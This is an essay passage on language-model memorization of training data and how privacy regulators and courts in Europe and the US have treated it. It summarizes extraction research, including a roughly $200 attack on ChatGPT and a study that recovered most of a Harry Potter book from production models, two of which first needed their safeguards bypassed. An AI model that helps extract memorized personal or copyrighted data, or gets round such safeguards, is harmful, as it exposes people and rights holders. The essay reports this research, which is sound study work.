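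Chance is a poor explanation for the repetition. A program choosing digits at random would have a chance of one in many millions of producing Fernando's number even once, and two companies' models gave it for unrelated businesses. But the repetition does not prove memorization. A web page might list his number by mistake, or the models might produce certain patterns of digits more often when they make up a Spanish phone number. The GPT-2 researchers could rule out these explanations because OpenAI searched the training data on their behalf. Fernando would need the same help from Google, and a record of any web pages that Gemini had retrieved.

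## Personal data and copyright: how the findings entered policy and law

The GPT-2 study helped raise two legal questions that experiments could not settle. The first is whether a model that can reproduce someone's phone number holds personal data, which its operator would have to keep secure and delete on request. The second is whether a model that can reproduce a page of a novel contains a copy of that page. Regulators and courts have given conflicting answers to both.

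### Privacy without secrecy

GPT-2's training text was public, so it isn't obvious that the model violated anyone's privacy. On a narrow view, it could do so only by revealing something confidential. Carlini and colleagues also used a broader idea, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. On this view, using information in a way that breaks the expectations of the setting where it was shared can violate privacy, even if the information was never secret. For example, the contact details of the man in the paper's first figure were meant for a software project.

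Their other example is a news story that GPT-2 generated about the real murder of a woman in 2013. The story attributed the murder to someone who died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. The two facts never appeared together in a training document, so this was not k-eidetic memorization, but the researchers counted it as a violation of contextual integrity. That label fits awkwardly, because the main problem with the story is that it is false, and it would be just as wrong in any other context.

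The BAIR post included the murder story too. In *Thoughts on “Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?”*, a blogger responded that the harm depends on a reader believing the story, and that the people who train a model don't control where its output appears. A false accusation in a customer service chat or a news article is much more dangerous than one that nobody reads. Some regulators later made a similar distinction between a model and the product built around it.

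Another early reader, in *Memorization of training data by neural language models* (2021), doubted the post's suggestion that developers should choose their training data more carefully. Someone would still have to decide what contextual integrity, the right to be forgotten and copyright require.

### Does a model hold personal data?

In Europe, those decisions fall largely under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about them. If a model's parameters contain personal data, these rights could apply to the model itself. That would be a serious problem for developers, who cannot simply look up one person's details in billions of parameters and remove them.

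In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. The paper gives the example of the name "Mia Müller", which a model splits into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's parameters reflect how often "ller" follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about Mia Müller. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those point to a particular person or a person's property. The Commissioner found no such link in word fragments or the relationships between them.

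This argument is persuasive for most of what a model learns, but less so for memorized text. A text file also stores a name as separate characters, none of which identifies anyone alone. Together they can still identify a person if they are put back in the right order, as happened to the man in the first figure.

The Commissioner's second argument for such cases relied on EU case law, under which a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. Extraction requires expertise, and checking the results requires access to training data that companies rarely publish. In the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, the researchers put the cost at about $200, but the Commissioner objected that this covered only the queries, not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

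The Commissioner cited the GPT-2 paper twice to support this argument, and neither citation fits well. In one, the Commissioner quoted the heading "Memorization Can Be Hard to Discover" as evidence that extraction takes a lot of effort, but under that heading Carlini and colleagues warn that better prompts might reveal more memorized text. In the other, the Commissioner cited the paper on the legal risks and ethics of such attacks, but it discusses only the ethics.

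The Commissioner also wrote that models typically reproduce training data only under targeted attack, referring specifically to models fine-tuned for particular tasks. GPT-2 had no such fine-tuning. The researchers found a memorized passage without any attack, among 1,000 samples of GPT-3's output that OpenAI had published. People can check some results without consulting the training data, because they can recognize their own phone numbers.

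Under the Hamburg position, someone about whom a chatbot gives false information can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure, but only for the system's inputs and outputs. The Commissioner also told organizations to guard against extraction. But under the same position, a company could lawfully use a model even if its developer had broken the law in training it.

Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) simplified this into a finding that models "don't memorize personal information". The Commissioner had accepted that researchers could extract training data and disputed only whether this meant the model stored personal data in the legal sense.

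Two days after the Hamburg paper, the Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position. It treated the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model holds personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that draws the data out in a given application. The same model could then hold personal data in one product but not in another.

### The European Data Protection Board's answer

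The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU and its closest neighbors. The Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In December 2024, the EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and said that national authorities must judge each model separately.

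The Board and the Hamburg Commissioner disagree about the order of two steps. The Commissioner holds that fragments and parameters do not relate to anyone, so the available means of extraction are irrelevant. The Board held that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and then asked what someone could get out of the model by means "reasonably likely to be used". Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data, whether by direct extraction or through queries, deliberate or accidental.

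GPT-2 would probably fail this test. Anyone can download it, and the researchers found the contact details of private individuals in a small sample of its output. A model that only a company's employees can use might pass more easily, because the Board allows authorities to consider who has access.

This opinion contains the clearest official link to Erlingsson's work. The Board supported a statement about research on extracting training data with a footnote listing six publications, including the GPT-2 paper with his name among the authors. The six also include "The Secret Revealer", a study of image models, but not *The Secret Sharer*. The footnote doesn't show that the GPT-2 paper determined the Board's conclusion. The legal question is older than that paper, since the footnote's first entry is a 2018 article by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards on whether data protection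 law covers models that remember their training data.

Among the training methods that may make people harder to identify, the Board lists regularization, a group of remedies for overfitting. *The Secret Sharer* had shown that two of these, weight decay and dropout, failed to protect its planted secrets. The Board put more emphasis on privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, which it introduced with the word "crucially", and it warned that no measure on its list was conclusive. It also noted that a model that survives a known attack has shown resistance only to that attack.

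If a model contains personal data, another company that uses it should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. This is stricter than the Hamburg position. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it, and unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. The EDPB (2025) repeated this in slides the following April, adding that "the bar is high". The opinion doesn't establish a general duty to delete or retrain models, and authorities choose a proportionate remedy in each case.

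Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) has since taken a view closer to the Board's. In its July 2025 announcement of a public consultation, the BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. It traced regulators' concern to the release of ChatGPT, not to the research on GPT-2.

### Is memorized text a copy?

Carlini and colleagues bring up copyright in the GPT-2 paper's introduction, where they describe a "prevailing wisdom" that any copying from a particular work would be "at most, *de minimis*", or too slight to matter legally. They cite a comment that Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sent to the US patent office in January 2020.

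The EFF's *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020) is about copyright and does not discuss privacy or extraction. In the quoted sentence, Walsh wrote that when people make works with tools trained on many copyrighted works, the degree of copying from each is "likely" to be minimal. Walsh also accepted that a simple system with very little training data might reproduce a work and infringe its copyright. The researchers cite the comment again for the view that extraction attacks are merely theoretical, but that view does not appear in it.

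Walsh's main example, however, was a website running GPT-2, whose output the comment describes as typically new text and not quotation from the training data. The researchers' finding that at least 0.1 percent of samples were memorized is compatible with "typically", but they also showed that the copying from a single work was not always minimal. Starting from a memorized snippet of code, they had the model continue until they had recovered an entire 1,450-line file word for word.

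The researchers could almost never recover the authors' names or the terms of use along with the code, often because these were in a separate file. Many free software licenses let anyone reuse code if they keep the copyright notice, so someone who accepted such code from a model could break that condition without knowing it.

Members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, were discussing the study within days. In a message to one of the project's mailing lists, titled *machine learning models and verbatim data output*, Wise pointed to the BAIR post and its "copyright, licensing, source and privacy implications" for Debian's machine learning policy. His message was only a suggestion and doesn't show that the policy changed.

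The BAIR post's best-known copyright example came from GPT-3. The researchers gave it the opening of the third chapter of the first Harry Potter novel, and it continued correctly for about 240 words, roughly 0.3 percent of the book, before making a mistake. Passages from Harry Potter appear all over the web, which would make memorization less worrying for privacy. But a famous book has the same copyright protection as an obscure one and is more likely to be memorized.

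In January 2024, the software developer Simon Willison returned to the example in a short post, also called *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (2024). He compared it with the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the newspaper gave examples of its articles that it said GPT-4 had reproduced. He did not suggest that the BAIR post had led to the lawsuit.

### The US Copyright Office

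The most detailed official treatment of memorized text is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, from May 2025. AI companies had told the Office that models contain no copies. OpenAI described the parameters as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships, and called memorization a rare bug. Others pointed out that a 4-gigabyte image model could not hold its 80,000 gigabytes of training pictures. Publishers countered that a model that produces a work nearly word for word must have retained it, whatever the technical process. Music companies had listed 500 cases in which Anthropic's model gave nearly identical lyrics when simply asked for them.

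The Office reconciled the two positions with A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann's argument that the patterns a model learns can be very general, or specific enough to be the memorized text itself. In one test, Meta's Llama 3 gave "green" a 20 percent chance of following "Colorless", and then each remaining word of Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a chance of more than 90 percent. The argument about file sizes shows that a model can't contain everything, but it may still contain some works.

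The Office reasoned that if a model can produce a close copy of a work the user didn't supply, the work must exist in some form in the parameters. In that case, it saw "a strong argument" that copying the parameters also copies the work. Copying a model that has not retained substantial protected expression does not infringe. This distinction also explained two conflicting US rulings. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge had called the claim that a model was itself an infringing work "nonsensical", but the writers had not alleged that it could reproduce their books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists had sufficiently alleged that protected material remained in the model, and the court let the claim proceed.

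The Copyright Office's discussion of memorization cites later studies by Carlini and others but neither of Erlingsson's papers. Its reasoning does not make every memorized passage unlawful, because a company can still argue fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training*, published on Techdirt, the EFF objected that training is a "highly transformative" use and that the Office had judged it by what people might later do with the model.

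The document's standing is also uncertain. According to *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, by the law firm Manatt, the Office released a pre-publication version less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. Manatt expected the document to have some persuasive authority in court.

### Munich and London

Two European courts reached different results within a week in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled on whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and output. The judge held that a model is not an infringing copy if it has never stored or contained a copyrighted work, even when its developer copied such works to train it.

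A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favor of GEMA, a German music rights organization, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed only as parameters. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. It also found that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the exception covers analyzing texts but not retaining them in a model.

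The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court could examine the lyrics, while the London judge was considering a model that, on the evidence, stored no images. Neither result depended on the GPT-2 study. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

### From one page to whole books

In May 2025, Cooper and colleagues published *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which tested whole books rather than a single page of Harry Potter. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing the text. That requires an average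 probability of almost 99 percent for each correct token.

The same model had memorized only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models do not memorize most books, in whole or in part, but that this model had memorized a few almost entirely.

In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models from early 2025 in *Extracting books from production language models*. They asked each model to continue a book from its opening and measured how much of the original appeared in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required an attempt to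 bypass their safeguards. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking.

These results make it hard to call memorization rare without saying what is being counted. Meta had cited a study in which a model memorized about one percent of its training data, but the U.S. Copyright Office noted that even this may not be trivial, since the dataset contained over 200 million documents. An average also hides large differences between works. Walsh's "at most, de minimis" still describes what Llama retained of *Sandman Slim*, but it is clearly wrong for Harry Potter. The book studies are much weaker evidence about personal data, because few people's phone numbers appear online as often as a bestselling novel.
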